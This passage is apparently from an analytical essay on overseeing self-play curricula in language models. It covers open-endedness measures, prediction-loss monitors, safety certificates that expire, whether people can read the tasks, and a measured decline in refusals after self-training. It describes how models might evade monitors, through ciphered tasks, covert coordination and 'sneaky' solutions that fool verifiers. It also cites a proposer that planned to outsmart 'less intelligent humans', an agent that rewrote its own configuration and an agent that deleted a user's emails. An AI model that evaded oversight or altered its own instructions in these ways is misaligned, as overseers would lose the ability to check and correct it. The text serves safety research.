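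Hughes and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a television. If it shows only random static, a fixed model has the same average loss on every later frame, so observer-based novelty is absent. By their formula it is missing from the start, although they write that it disappears once the observer has learned the distribution. If someone keeps switching to new, unrelated random channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so observer learnability fails.

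The choice of loss determines which features of an artifact matter. For example, an overseer could score predictions of a task's subject or of its whole text. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without knowledge of the system, because an observer who could choose it afterwards might ignore the artifacts and find any system open-ended. An overseer might therefore choose a loss that misses something important. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, notes a similar weakness in most definitions of open-endedness. Scoring the whole text reduces this problem, but a dangerous new idea might change only a few words of a long task and barely affect the average loss.

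### A table of prediction losses

To turn the definition into a monitor, an overseer could train a small language model on the tasks in the order they appeared, save a copy at several points, and test each copy on later tasks. At 200 tokens per task, the 96,000 proposals in a run of Absolute Zero would be about 19 million tokens, a small amount of training data even for a small model. Nobody appears to have tried this on a language model's curriculum.

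A suitable loss is bits per character, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to each character that came next. The losses in this table are invented.

| Stream of tasks | Predictor trained up to | Loss at step 350 | Loss at step 400 | Loss at step 450 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stale | step 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stale | step 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stale | step 300 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
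| Open-ended | step 100 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Open-ended | step 200 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Open-ended | step 300 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Pure noise | step 100 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Pure noise | step 200 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Pure noise | step 300 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Observer-based novelty appears as a loss that rises from left to right, and observer learnability as a loss that falls from top to bottom within a stream. The open-ended stream has both. The stale stream repeats a few exercises that the predictor had already learned by step 100. The noise consists of random digits, all ten equally likely, so no predictor can do better than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The stale stream and the noise meet neither condition, so only the size of the loss distinguishes them. If the proposer switched from random digits to random letters at step 400, the loss would rise from left to right without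 falling from top to bottom, as with the changing television channels.

Hughes and colleagues sketch a similar grid for a compression-based version of their definition, which they conjecture is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions. The two versions are close because a predictor's loss on a text, measured in bits, is also the length to which it could compress that text.

A high, flat loss doesn't prove that the tasks are random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) separates noise from structure that an observer can learn. Its simplest estimate of structure is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss on successive batches is 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, then stays at 1.0, the area is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7. For random digits, the area is close to zero.

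However, Finzi and colleagues stress that the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power. For example, the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks like noise to any realistic observer who lacks the secret starting value. If a proposer wrote its tasks in a cipher, they might look like noise to every predictor the overseer could train.

### Random drift can pass the test

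In the open-ended stream, the loss depends only on the gap between the predictor's last training step and the task. A gap of 250 steps gives a loss of 1.40 whether the predictor stopped at step 100 or step 200. A curriculum that wanders at random can produce the same pattern.

Suppose some feature of the tasks changes at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ². The best prediction of its value at step T is its latest known value, from step t, and the expected squared error is (T − t)σ². The error increases with T and decreases with t, so both conditions hold even though the tasks aren't building on anything. The definition therefore allows noise that accumulates, although it excludes pure noise.

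An overseer could check for this by comparing a predictor given only the last ten steps before its cut-off with one given the whole history. In a random walk, the older tasks add no predictive information once the latest value is known, so if they do improve the predictions, the curriculum has some longer-term structure.

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object more generally that novelty and learnability don't show whether an agent is becoming more capable. They propose measuring the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward, the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that reward on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its average bit-equivalent in proportion to time. An environment with only eight possible actions is therefore not open-ended, however large the rewards, because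 an agent never needs more than the three bits that specify any one of the eight.

Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions that don't change the environment. In self-play, the solver's progress changes which tasks earn the proposer a reward, so their measure can't yet replace the loss table. But the objection is sound, and an overseer has to test the solver to know whether a curriculum is making it more capable.

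### Two partial applications

*ROTATE* (2025) trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in games and argues that this training satisfies the definition. The artifacts are the teammates that the system generates one after another, and the observer is the agent. The loss is the agent's regret, which is how much better the best possible partner for that teammate would have done than the agent.

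The paper says that observer-based novelty holds "by construction", because the system trains each new teammate to maximize the current agent's regret. This doesn't follow. If the system fully succeeded in maximizing the regret of the agent saved at iteration t, no later teammate could cause that agent more regret, and observer-based novelty would fail. (The training objective also rewards teammates for being competent, which leaves some room for later teammates to be worse for the old agent.)

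The evidence for observer learnability is that the agent's scores rise with training, but those scores come from play with a fixed set of test teammates, not with the teammates the system generated later. Pairing every saved agent with every later teammate would fill in the loss table directly.

The results for R-Zero already contain part of such a table, with the solver as observer and its failure rate as the loss. The questions became steadily harder for the solver saved after the first round, so its row rises, as observer-based novelty requires. But on the third set, the third round's solver did only 3.5 points better than the first round's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 200 questions. A proper test would also use a solver that hadn't trained on questions from that round.

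Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer in this way. When the observer is the solver, observer learnability is close to solver learnability, because predicting a task well means solving it. We can infer little from this about whether an overseer outside the system could predict what the proposer will write next.

### Whose loss should count

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find all the designs new but learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would be surprised by the designs and learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand the designs but might find nothing new in them. Similarly, an average Go player stops learning from the superhuman program AlphaZero earlier than an expert does, because its play becomes too strange to learn from.

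A strong model may also keep learning from a curriculum after a person has stopped. People can't give a probability for every character, but an overseer could show them ten possible tasks, only one of them from step 450, and ask how likely each is to be the real one. Someone with no idea would give all ten the same probability, for a loss of 3.32 bits. Suppose a strong model and a person each take this test after seeing the history up to step 100, then 200, then 300. The model's loss falls from 1.8 to 1.4 to 1.0 bits, while the person's falls from 2.6 to 2.4 and stays there. The curriculum is then still learnable for the model after step 200, but not for the person.

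For safety, Hughes and colleagues argue that human observers should take priority, because an AI with a better memory might judge itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow it. This seems right for deciding when to stop or slow a run. But the model's loss also helps to explain the person's. If the person has stopped improving and the model hasn't, the tasks contain structure that the person is missing. If neither is improving, the tasks could be noise or have structure that neither can learn. An overseer should record both losses and treat a widening gap as a warning.

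The loss also depends on which model makes the predictions. A predictor from the same family as the proposer may do well because it shares the proposer's tendencies, and a low loss would then be weak evidence that other observers could predict the tasks. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) rewards an image-making system for the drop in one model's loss as that model learns. An overseer should be wary of using a monitor's loss as a reward in this way, because the proposer could learn to write tasks that suit that one predictor.

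Human forgetting is another complication. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading Wikipedia who forgets what a derivative is and then finds the article on the chain rule harder. A person who has read thousands of tasks may likewise predict worse than one who has read a few hundred, even if the proposer has not changed. Being able to predict a task is also different from being able to follow or check it, so these abilities need separate tests.

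Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation of the data. No computer can carry out this method exactly, and eventual agreement helps little in a run of 500 steps.

### What a finite run can show

Like the classes of evolutionary activity, both conditions refer to an infinitely long run. One clear case in which more history makes predictions worse refutes observer learnability, but no finite run can confirm it. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute observer-based novelty, because the least predictable task so far might be the least predictable ever, and a curriculum that has been stuck for 300 steps might produce something harder to predict at the next step.

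Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. This definition doesn't quite work if taken literally, because the last artifact before the horizon has no later one to compare it with. If the harder artifact can come after the horizon, the observer can't check for it. In practice, an overseer would look for an upward trend in each row of the table.

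Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month, so they use that as its horizon. López-Díaz and colleagues similarly describe biological evolution as "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales.

Even within a finite run, the learnability condition is too strict for noisy data. Ten saved dates give 120 ways of choosing t < t′ < T. If each comparison has a 5% chance of coming out the wrong way by luck, six will on average, and one is enough to fail the test. Hughes and colleagues offer a weaker version, in which the probability that a longer history fails to reduce the loss must be below some small number δ. They also note that the averages in their definition are, in practice, taken over identical copies of the system. An overseer usually has only one run. The overseer can average over the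 tasks in each step instead, but this can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this definition to argue that a safety assessment made at one date can't be relied on indefinitely. Their argument has five steps:

1. If a system is open-ended, an observer who stops learning at time t will always face some later artifact that is harder to predict.
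2. At time t, the observer can judge the safety of future artifacts only with what it has learned so far. The estimated risk of artifact T is R(t, T), the harm that the observer at time t expects from it.
3. An artifact counts as acceptably safe if R(t, T) is no greater than a threshold ε.
4. The risk may be within the threshold for an artifact soon after t but above it for a later one. Sheth and colleagues call this a failure of the safety certificate.
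5. Safety therefore has to be assessed continuously as the system changes.

The fourth step defines failure but doesn't prove that it will happen. The definition is also weaker than it sounds, because the observer calculates both risks at time t and so already knows that it can't vouch for the later artifact. To describe a failure that surprises the observer, the formula would need a second observation time, so that the later artifact could look safe at time t but unsafe to an observer who has read more of the history.

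An expiry date is still useful. Suppose an observer gives a 99% chance that the next task will be on a familiar, harmless subject and a 1% chance that it will be on some other subject, where the average harm is 5 on some scale. The estimated risk is 0.05, which is within a threshold of 0.1. If the chance of another subject rises to 10% for tasks 300 steps later, their estimated risk is 0.5, so the certificate doesn't cover them, even if they all turn out to be harmless.

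An overseer could use the loss table to estimate roughly how long an assessment stays valid. If the overseer accepted a prediction loss of up to 1.40 bits, an assessment made at step 100 of the open-ended stream would last until step 350, and one made at step 200 until step 450. Observer learnability is also a reason to expect that renewing an assessment would help, since reading the tasks from steps 101 to 300 reduces the loss at step 450 from 1.80 to 1.00 bits. Renewal would not reduce the loss for a stream of pure noise.

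Sheth and colleagues support their case with reported incidents involving OpenClaw, a software agent. In one, the agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. This is weak evidence for their argument, because the agent lost a constraint and didn't produce anything novel. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This is better evidence, because the new instructions would have made any assessment from before the first night out of date. Neither incident involved training tasks that an agent had created for itself.

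### From "hard to predict" to "may be harmful"

Sheth and colleagues conclude from observer-based novelty that later artifacts have a lower average probability under the observer's model, but even this doesn't strictly follow. Suppose the model gives each of today's tasks a probability of 0.5, so the average loss is 1 bit. Later, most tasks are easy to predict but rare ones are extremely surprising, so the model gives nine tasks in ten a probability of 0.99 and the tenth a probability of 0.0001. The average loss rises to about 1.34 bits, but the average probability also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.89.

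The larger gap in the argument is that observer-based novelty is defined by prediction loss, which doesn't measure harm. A proposer could write a series of problems about prime numbers, each harder to predict than the last, without any of them being dangerous. A curriculum that moved towards malicious code by the same small amount at every step would be dangerous, yet easy to predict.

Sheth and colleagues partly acknowledge this. When they define a similar certificate for alignment with human values, they write that its failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires a notion of alignment. Their certificate for harm also needs a separate measure of how harmful each artifact is.

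The missing premise is that a meaningful share of the tasks the observer can't predict are harmful. The argument's strength depends on the size of that share. If one unpredictable task in 100,000 were seriously harmful, a run of 96,000 proposals, all unpredictable, would have about a 62% chance of including at least one seriously harmful proposal. If the share were one in ten million, the chance would be about 1%. The share is probably much higher for a proposer that can write any program and use a network than for one that can write only arithmetic problems. An overseer can estimate it only by examining what the tasks contain, because either share could produce the same prediction losses.

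If an overseer's evidence that a run is safe comes from reading its earlier tasks, that evidence becomes less relevant as later tasks become harder to predict from them. The overseer then has good reason to assess the run again, although the unpredictability is not evidence that the new tasks are harmful.

### Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential to artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks better than any human, because such a system would have to keep finding solutions that people had not found. In their view, a developer who wants to build one can't avoid open-endedness, even if it makes assessments expire. They also argued in 2024 that the language models of the time were not open-ended, since an observer who could model their fixed training data would eventually stop being surprised.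 That reason doesn't apply to self-play, which keeps producing new training data.

The claim that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman AI seems too strong. A system that outperformed every human on every existing task and then stopped improving would be superhuman, but an observer who kept learning might eventually find nothing new in what it produced. A system could also be superhuman without being open-ended for people if it made discoveries that no human could learn from. The argument works better for AI that is meant to keep making discoveries that people can use.

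Hughes and colleagues believe that people can and should guide an open-ended system towards knowledge they can understand and benefit from. By their definition, a system would stop being open-ended for human observers if people could no longer learn from what it produced, so Hughes and colleagues treat human understanding as part of the goal. They suggest designing systems to explain themselves and keeping people involved in choosing directions. A system should also alert its users to unexpected and possibly important artifacts, they say. They describe steering a system effectively while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

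Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give one reason why guidance may be difficult. They argue that a system capable of open-ended innovation has to invent new concepts, and that a fixed evaluator often can't judge a new concept's worth because some of the concept's uses become apparent only after people or machines start working with it. They call this the "verifier gap". They discuss useful concepts, but a fixed list of warning signs would probably fail in the same way for dangerous ones.

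## Tasks that people cannot follow or check

People can guide a curriculum that an AI system sets for itself only if they understand the tasks in it. A task can be uninterpretable in at least three ways. A person may be unable to understand what it requires, check an answer to it, or say what skill the solver gains by practising it. A task can have any one of these problems without the other two, so a measure that detects one may miss the others.

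### An example of each failure

Suppose the proposer writes a 300-line program with meaningless variable names and asks for an input that makes it return 42. A person may not know what the program computes, but anyone can check an answer by running it. It is also clear enough that the task requires working backwards through code.

A different task is to find the shortest program that prints a given 1,000-digit number. The task is easy to understand, and it requires skill at finding patterns in data. A person can check that a program prints the number, but no general method can prove that there isn't a shorter one.

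In a third task, two copies of the model see the same ten words and each picks one without communicating. Both earn a reward if their choices match. A person can easily understand the rules and check the result, but can't tell what the copies are learning. They might be learning which words are popular, or how to coordinate in ways that outsiders can't follow, which could help them evade monitoring.

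In Absolute Zero, Python can check every answer, so an overseer's main problem is understanding the tasks and what they train. Checking is a more serious problem in systems without a verifier, such as R-Zero, whose labels became less accurate from round to round.

### What Absolute Zero logged about its tasks

Zhao and colleagues logged two measures of complexity and two of diversity for the tasks proposed in a run that started from their base model:

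- The ComplexiPy score measures cognitive complexity. It adds a point for each loop or branch in a program, and further points for each one nested inside another.
- The Halstead metric is based on how many operators (such as +) and operands (such as variables) the program contains.
- Program edit distance is the average number of changes needed to turn a new program's syntax tree into those of the example programs in the prompt.
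- Answer diversity is 1 − p, where p is the share of all answers so far that are the same as this one.

All four rose during training, although none was part of the reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the proposer implicitly optimized for them. The rise is not very surprising, because the proposer was prompted to produce most of it. Its prompt requires "deep algorithmic reasoning", suggests complex data structures and control flow, and lists difficulty and difference from the examples among its evaluation criteria. The reward is also higher for tasks that the solver rarely gets right. Answer diversity would probably rise a little anyway as the history grows, because an answer that has appeared once makes up a smaller share of a longer history.

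One of the paper's examples is a complicated program that is easy to misread. The proposer describes a puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, and the comments in its code mention zigzag patterns, hill climbing and prime numbers. But the program uses only the list's length, never the values in it. It returns 16 numbers, which are the same for any list of 20 items. A person who relied on the comments would misunderstand the task, which could be solved immediately by anyone who noticed that only the length matters.

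Deleting the comments may not be an improvement. When Zhao and colleagues removed them to make the tasks harder, performance dropped significantly, perhaps because the comments had contained hints for the solver.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the programs the solver wrote for induction tasks with the proposer's programs that did the same job. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 higher on average for cognitive complexity, and the researchers infer that the proposer often makes its code look more convoluted.

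That is a small difference. A single unnested `if` statement adds a whole point, so 0.27 could mean that about one program in four had an extra `if`, or that a few programs were far more convoluted than necessary. The paper doesn't report the spread or the typical score. Some of the gap may also come from the test, because the solver only has to match a few inputs and outputs and can omit any branch they don't exercise. The comparison is still a good idea because it separates complexity the job requires from complexity the proposer added.

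### A long routine program and a short obscure one

Without such a comparison, complexity is a poor proxy for whether people can understand a task. Suppose one program returns the sales tax rate for any of the 50 US states, using a separate `if` statement for each state, and another has a single line that returns `(n & (n - 1)) == 0`.

| | Tax rates | Single line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | over 50 | 1 |
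| Cognitive complexity | 50 | 0 |
| Compressed size | several hundred bytes | about 40 bytes |
| Easy to say what it does? | yes | no, for most people |

For positive whole numbers, the single line tests whether n is a power of two by checking that n and n − 1 have no 1s in the same binary position, which is true only of powers of two. The line has no loops or branches, so its cognitive complexity is zero. An overseer who read the highest-scoring programs first would read the tax table and skip this line, although it is the one that needs explaining.

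*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) studies "atoms of confusion", which are small, common patterns of valid code that make programs harder for people to understand. It finds that a language model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rises along with signs of confusion in programmers' brain activity. An overseer could use perplexity to find confusing lines that a complexity score would miss.

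The complexity score still carries some information. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) pooled earlier experiments with human readers and found that the score correlates with how long people take to understand code and how understandable they rate it. But the paper does not identify a threshold above which code becomes too hard to understand. The correlation may also be weaker in self-play, because there the programs' author has a reason to make them difficult, which was not the case in those experiments.

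Compressed length has the same weakness in both directions. It ranks the tax table as the harder program, and it would rank a request to copy a long random string as harder still. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tests whether a model can recover meaning from a dense mixture of languages, symbols and abbreviations that is deliberately not written for human readers. The paper warns that perplexity and bits per byte measure how hard a text is for a model to predict, not whether anyone can understand it. The warning also applies to the predictive observers in definitions of open-endedness.

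### The "uh-oh moment"

The most widely discussed text from Absolute Zero is a short piece of reasoning that the Llama-3.1-8B version wrote at step 132. The model was the proposer, apparently for a task in which the solver has to predict a program's output. It planned to design "an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would keep machine learning models guessing and its peers puzzled. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the passage ended with "This is for the brains behind the future."

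Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several instances of worrying reasoning from the Llama version and conclude that the method still needs oversight. *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, a LessWrong forum discussion, begins by citing the passage and asking whether existing alignment proposals can handle a system that expands its own range of tasks. The alarming reading is that the model had begun to treat people as inferior opponents while choosing what to practise.

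The most straightforward interpretation is that the model was following its instructions in an overexcited style. As the proposer, it was instructed to write a program that is hard to work out, and to begin by planning how the program would be challenging. The prompt also included the information that a "test subject" would attempt the program, and described the exercise as an "I.Q. test". A person setting puzzles under those instructions might well talk about outsmarting people. The instructions don't account for the phrase "less intelligent humans", but one odd phrase from a small model is weak evidence of a goal.

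The plain reading seems much more likely, and an overseer could test it. If the untrained Llama model produces similar remarks from the same prompt, training didn't cause them. If the remarks disappear when the prompt asks for an easy exercise, the request for difficulty probably caused them. If they become more frequent during training under an unchanged prompt, the alarming reading would be more plausible.

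Neither reading should depend too heavily on the text of the chain of thought. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill says there is no guarantee that a chain of thought is meaningful "in any sense". An overseer therefore has less reason to be alarmed by a troubling passage or reassured by reasoning that looks harmless.

For legibility, the start of the passage matters more than the line about humans. It states an intention to write convoluted code, which the prompt and reward both encourage. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raises a more specific worry, that a proposer might discover that some tasks have low success rates because the solver is reluctant to do them. Reluctance and difficulty affect the reward in the same way, so training might teach the solver to overcome its scruples. A person could understand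 and check every one of these tasks without realizing what the tasks were training the solver to do.

### Convoluted theorems

The best evidence that this kind of reward can make tasks convoluted comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A proposer was given a theorem that the solver had not yet proved and wrote a simpler, related one. The proposer's reward followed Absolute Zero's formula, which favours rarely solved tasks, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in each batch also received no reward.

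With only that reward, the proposer began to write theorems with long conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had such conclusions, but the share among the proposer's theorems rose to over 80% according to one part of the paper and nearly 100% according to another. The average conclusion became almost ten times as long as in the original set. Proving any one part of "A or B or C" proves the whole theorem, so a theorem of this form can look elaborate without requiring much more mathematics.

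Bailey and colleagues largely prevented this by adding a "Guide", a frozen copy of the starting model that scored each proposed theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward became the product of the two scores, so a convoluted theorem received a low reward even if the solver rarely proved it. With the Guide, the length of the conclusions and the share with alternatives stayed close to their original levels.

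The Guide improved learning modestly. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the original theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Self-play without the Guide still did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, despite its convoluted theorems. Developers therefore have some performance reason to keep tasks clear, but it may not be enough to ensure that people can follow them.

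The Guide also depended on people reading tasks. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions by looking through proposed theorems during a long test run, finding flaws and telling the Guide to penalize them. They expect harder problems to need a Guide that learns which theorems are useful. Such a Guide might learn to rate highly theorems that help the solver but that people find obscure, and overseers would then no longer have a fixed standard of clarity.

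In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) also note that proposers tend towards artificially complex theorems of little fundamental interest, and they treat this as a problem of diversity. They represent theorems as points in a network and propose measuring how widely the training theorems cover it. Writing many elaborate variations on one theorem should then count for less than reaching a new part of the network. This might reduce the artificial complexity, but a theorem in a new part of the network could still be hard for people to understand.

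### Does useful training text have to be readable?

Several experiments have measured the legibility of models' reasoning rather than of tasks, but they help to show whether text that is useful for training tends to be readable.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about overlapping events. They compared reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 with summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. R1's reasoning produced the best results in three of the four models. Groups of 25 people then rated each kind of text on a five-point scale. They rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for R1's text, 4.55 for the summaries and 4.56 for the algorithm's text. They rated the mental effort at 4.65 for R1's text and 2.31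 for the algorithm's.

This is good evidence that the most useful training text isn't always the easiest to read, at least for one kind of question. But Bhambri and colleagues only asked people whether they understood, without testing them. The summaries are encouraging because they suggest that R1's reasoning was tiring to read rather than incomprehensible.

An automatic rater scored the same model much more favorably. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Converted to percentages, the legibility scores of five models ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%.

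These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two studies used different questions and Emmons and colleagues deliberately don't penalize long-windedness or wrong turns. Their rater also passed basic checks, giving much lower scores when the researchers replaced words with nonsense or put the text into code. But a model may find long reasoning easier to follow than a person does. Repeating the ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results, which doesn't address that possibility, because two related models could differ from people in the same way. An overseer who adapted this method to tasks a system sets for itself should have people score a sample as well.

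Comparisons between models suggest a weaker link between ability and legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. It gave weaker models longer and longer openings of each piece and measured how often they then reached the right answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39.

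The trend has large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The paper's overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance. The study also compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that further training makes a given model's reasoning less legible.

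Developers can train for legibility directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller model could verify. People working under time limits became more accurate at checking these solutions as training continued. But the method also trains a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier, and people became less accurate at checking those. A proposer rewarded for appearing legible might likewise learn to write convincing descriptions that misstate what its tasks do.

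Making a model's solutions more legible can also reduce their accuracy, which *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a "legibility tax". One suspected cause is that a single model has to learn to be correct and checkable at the same time. The paper leaves the solver fixed and trains a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form, which made them more legible without reducing accuracy. It judges the improvement in legibility qualitatively and leaves human studies that would measure it precisely to future work. The loss of accuracy may also have another cause, because the model trained in the ordinary way didn't reason before writing its solutions. A translator is still promising for self-play because it doesn't change the proposer, but the overseer would have to check that the translation keeps any oddities in the original task.

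### Testing people directly

The most direct test of understanding is whether someone can make correct predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a two-phase version for a model's answers:

1. The predictor sees a question x, the model's answer y and a changed question x′, and predicts the model's answer to x′.
2. The predictor makes the prediction again after seeing an explanation e of the original answer.

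The value of the explanation is accuracy in the second phase minus accuracy in the first. If a person predicts 40 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 70 with them, the explanations are worth 30 percentage points. Changing the question matters because an explanation of y often contains y, so predicting the original answer would show nothing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with people and AI judges.

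For a self-made programming task, the overseer could keep the program and change its input. A good explanation of the matrix puzzle would include the fact that only the length of the list affects the output. A person could then predict that a different list of 20 items would return the same numbers. An explanation based on the program's comments would make the person's predictions worse.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two Qwen models to explain their unusual behaviours and mistakes, then tested whether the explanations helped five other models predict what the Qwen models would do. Before the training, the explanations didn't help. After it, they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. An overseer should therefore test explanations with the people who will review the tasks, since results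 from one predictor may not apply to another.

People can understand a task and still fail to predict its answer. For example, a program might halve a number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1. Anyone can follow these rules, but few people would guess that 26 takes 10 steps and 27 takes 111. The test works better if the overseer also asks people to explain what the program does.

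The overseer could check whether people know what skills tasks train by asking several people to label the tasks independently. Simple agreement can be misleading when one label is common. Suppose two people each label 90% of tasks "list handling" and the rest "other", and their labels match on 90% of tasks. They would agree on 82% by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

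Even perfect agreement on a label wouldn't show that it is right. Most people would label Absolute Zero's tasks "programming", but training on them improved the coding version of the 7-billion-parameter model by 15.2 points on mathematics and only 5.0 on coding. An overseer could find out what the solver learns from a group of tasks by training a copy of it on that group alone and testing the copy on a wide range of skills.

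## Why an unfamiliar task is not the same as a dangerous one

Training a copy of the model on some of its tasks can reveal a dangerous skill, but measures of novelty, diversity and predictability can't, because they compare tasks only with other tasks. Whether a task is new and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
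| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | The 500th exercise in sorting a list | The 500th exercise in getting past a password check |
| New | The first exercise about musical scales | The first exercise in hiding a program from a virus scanner |

Drift tests and novelty scores help to separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones (the rows), but an overseer needs to separate harmless tasks from dangerous ones (the columns). Someone who read only the most novel tasks would spend time on musical scales and might never see the 500th password exercise, because it resembles so many earlier ones. If password exercises were already common in the reference distribution, a drift test might never have flagged them.

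### Three ways a curriculum can be dangerous

Reading tasks one at a time is a good way to find only the first of these dangers:

- A task is harmful in itself. For example, it asks the solver to write working ransomware.
- A set of harmless tasks builds a dangerous ability. Suppose a curriculum contains exercises in reading binary file formats, finding inputs that crash a program, and fitting code into very little memory. Programmers have good reasons to practise all of these, but a model that became excellent at them would be well prepared to write software that breaks into computers.
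- Training on harmless tasks weakens the model's refusals. The solver may learn nothing dangerous, but it becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

Greater ability and greater willingness also increase each other's risk, so a model that codes better and refuses less is more dangerous than a model with only one of those changes.

### Refusals before and after self-training

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025). They call self-improvement that leads to harmful results nobody intended "misevolution". They compared four of the models that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero, each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from.

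Shao and colleagues report the percentage of responses that an automated judge considered safe on HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,300). For RedCode-Gen, which asks for 160 malicious programs and was run only on the coding models, they report the percentage of requests that the model refused.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
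| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 comparisons show a decline. Some are small enough to be chance on their own, such as the 2.7-point drop on HEx-PHI, which amounts to eight requests. But even the smallest drop on SALAD-Bench is about 1,200 requests. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 requests to refusing one.

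However, the starting models were not very safe. They were base models, without the usual assistant training, and they already gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests. The results therefore show the loss of fairly weak safeguards. But Shao and colleagues also found a decline in safety in AgentGen, which started from a 70-billion-parameter assistant model and trained on planning tasks in generated environments.

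Greater ability may explain part of the change. HarmBench counts a response as harmful only if it does the harmful thing, so a clumsy attempt can count as safe. The smaller coding model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 19.9% to 31.7% during training, so it would probably make fewer clumsy attempts. Greater ability can't explain the RedCode-Gen result, because that benchmark doesn't count failed code as a refusal. A model trained entirely on code may have become more likely to answer any request with code, but if the request is for malware, the response is harmful whatever the reason for it.

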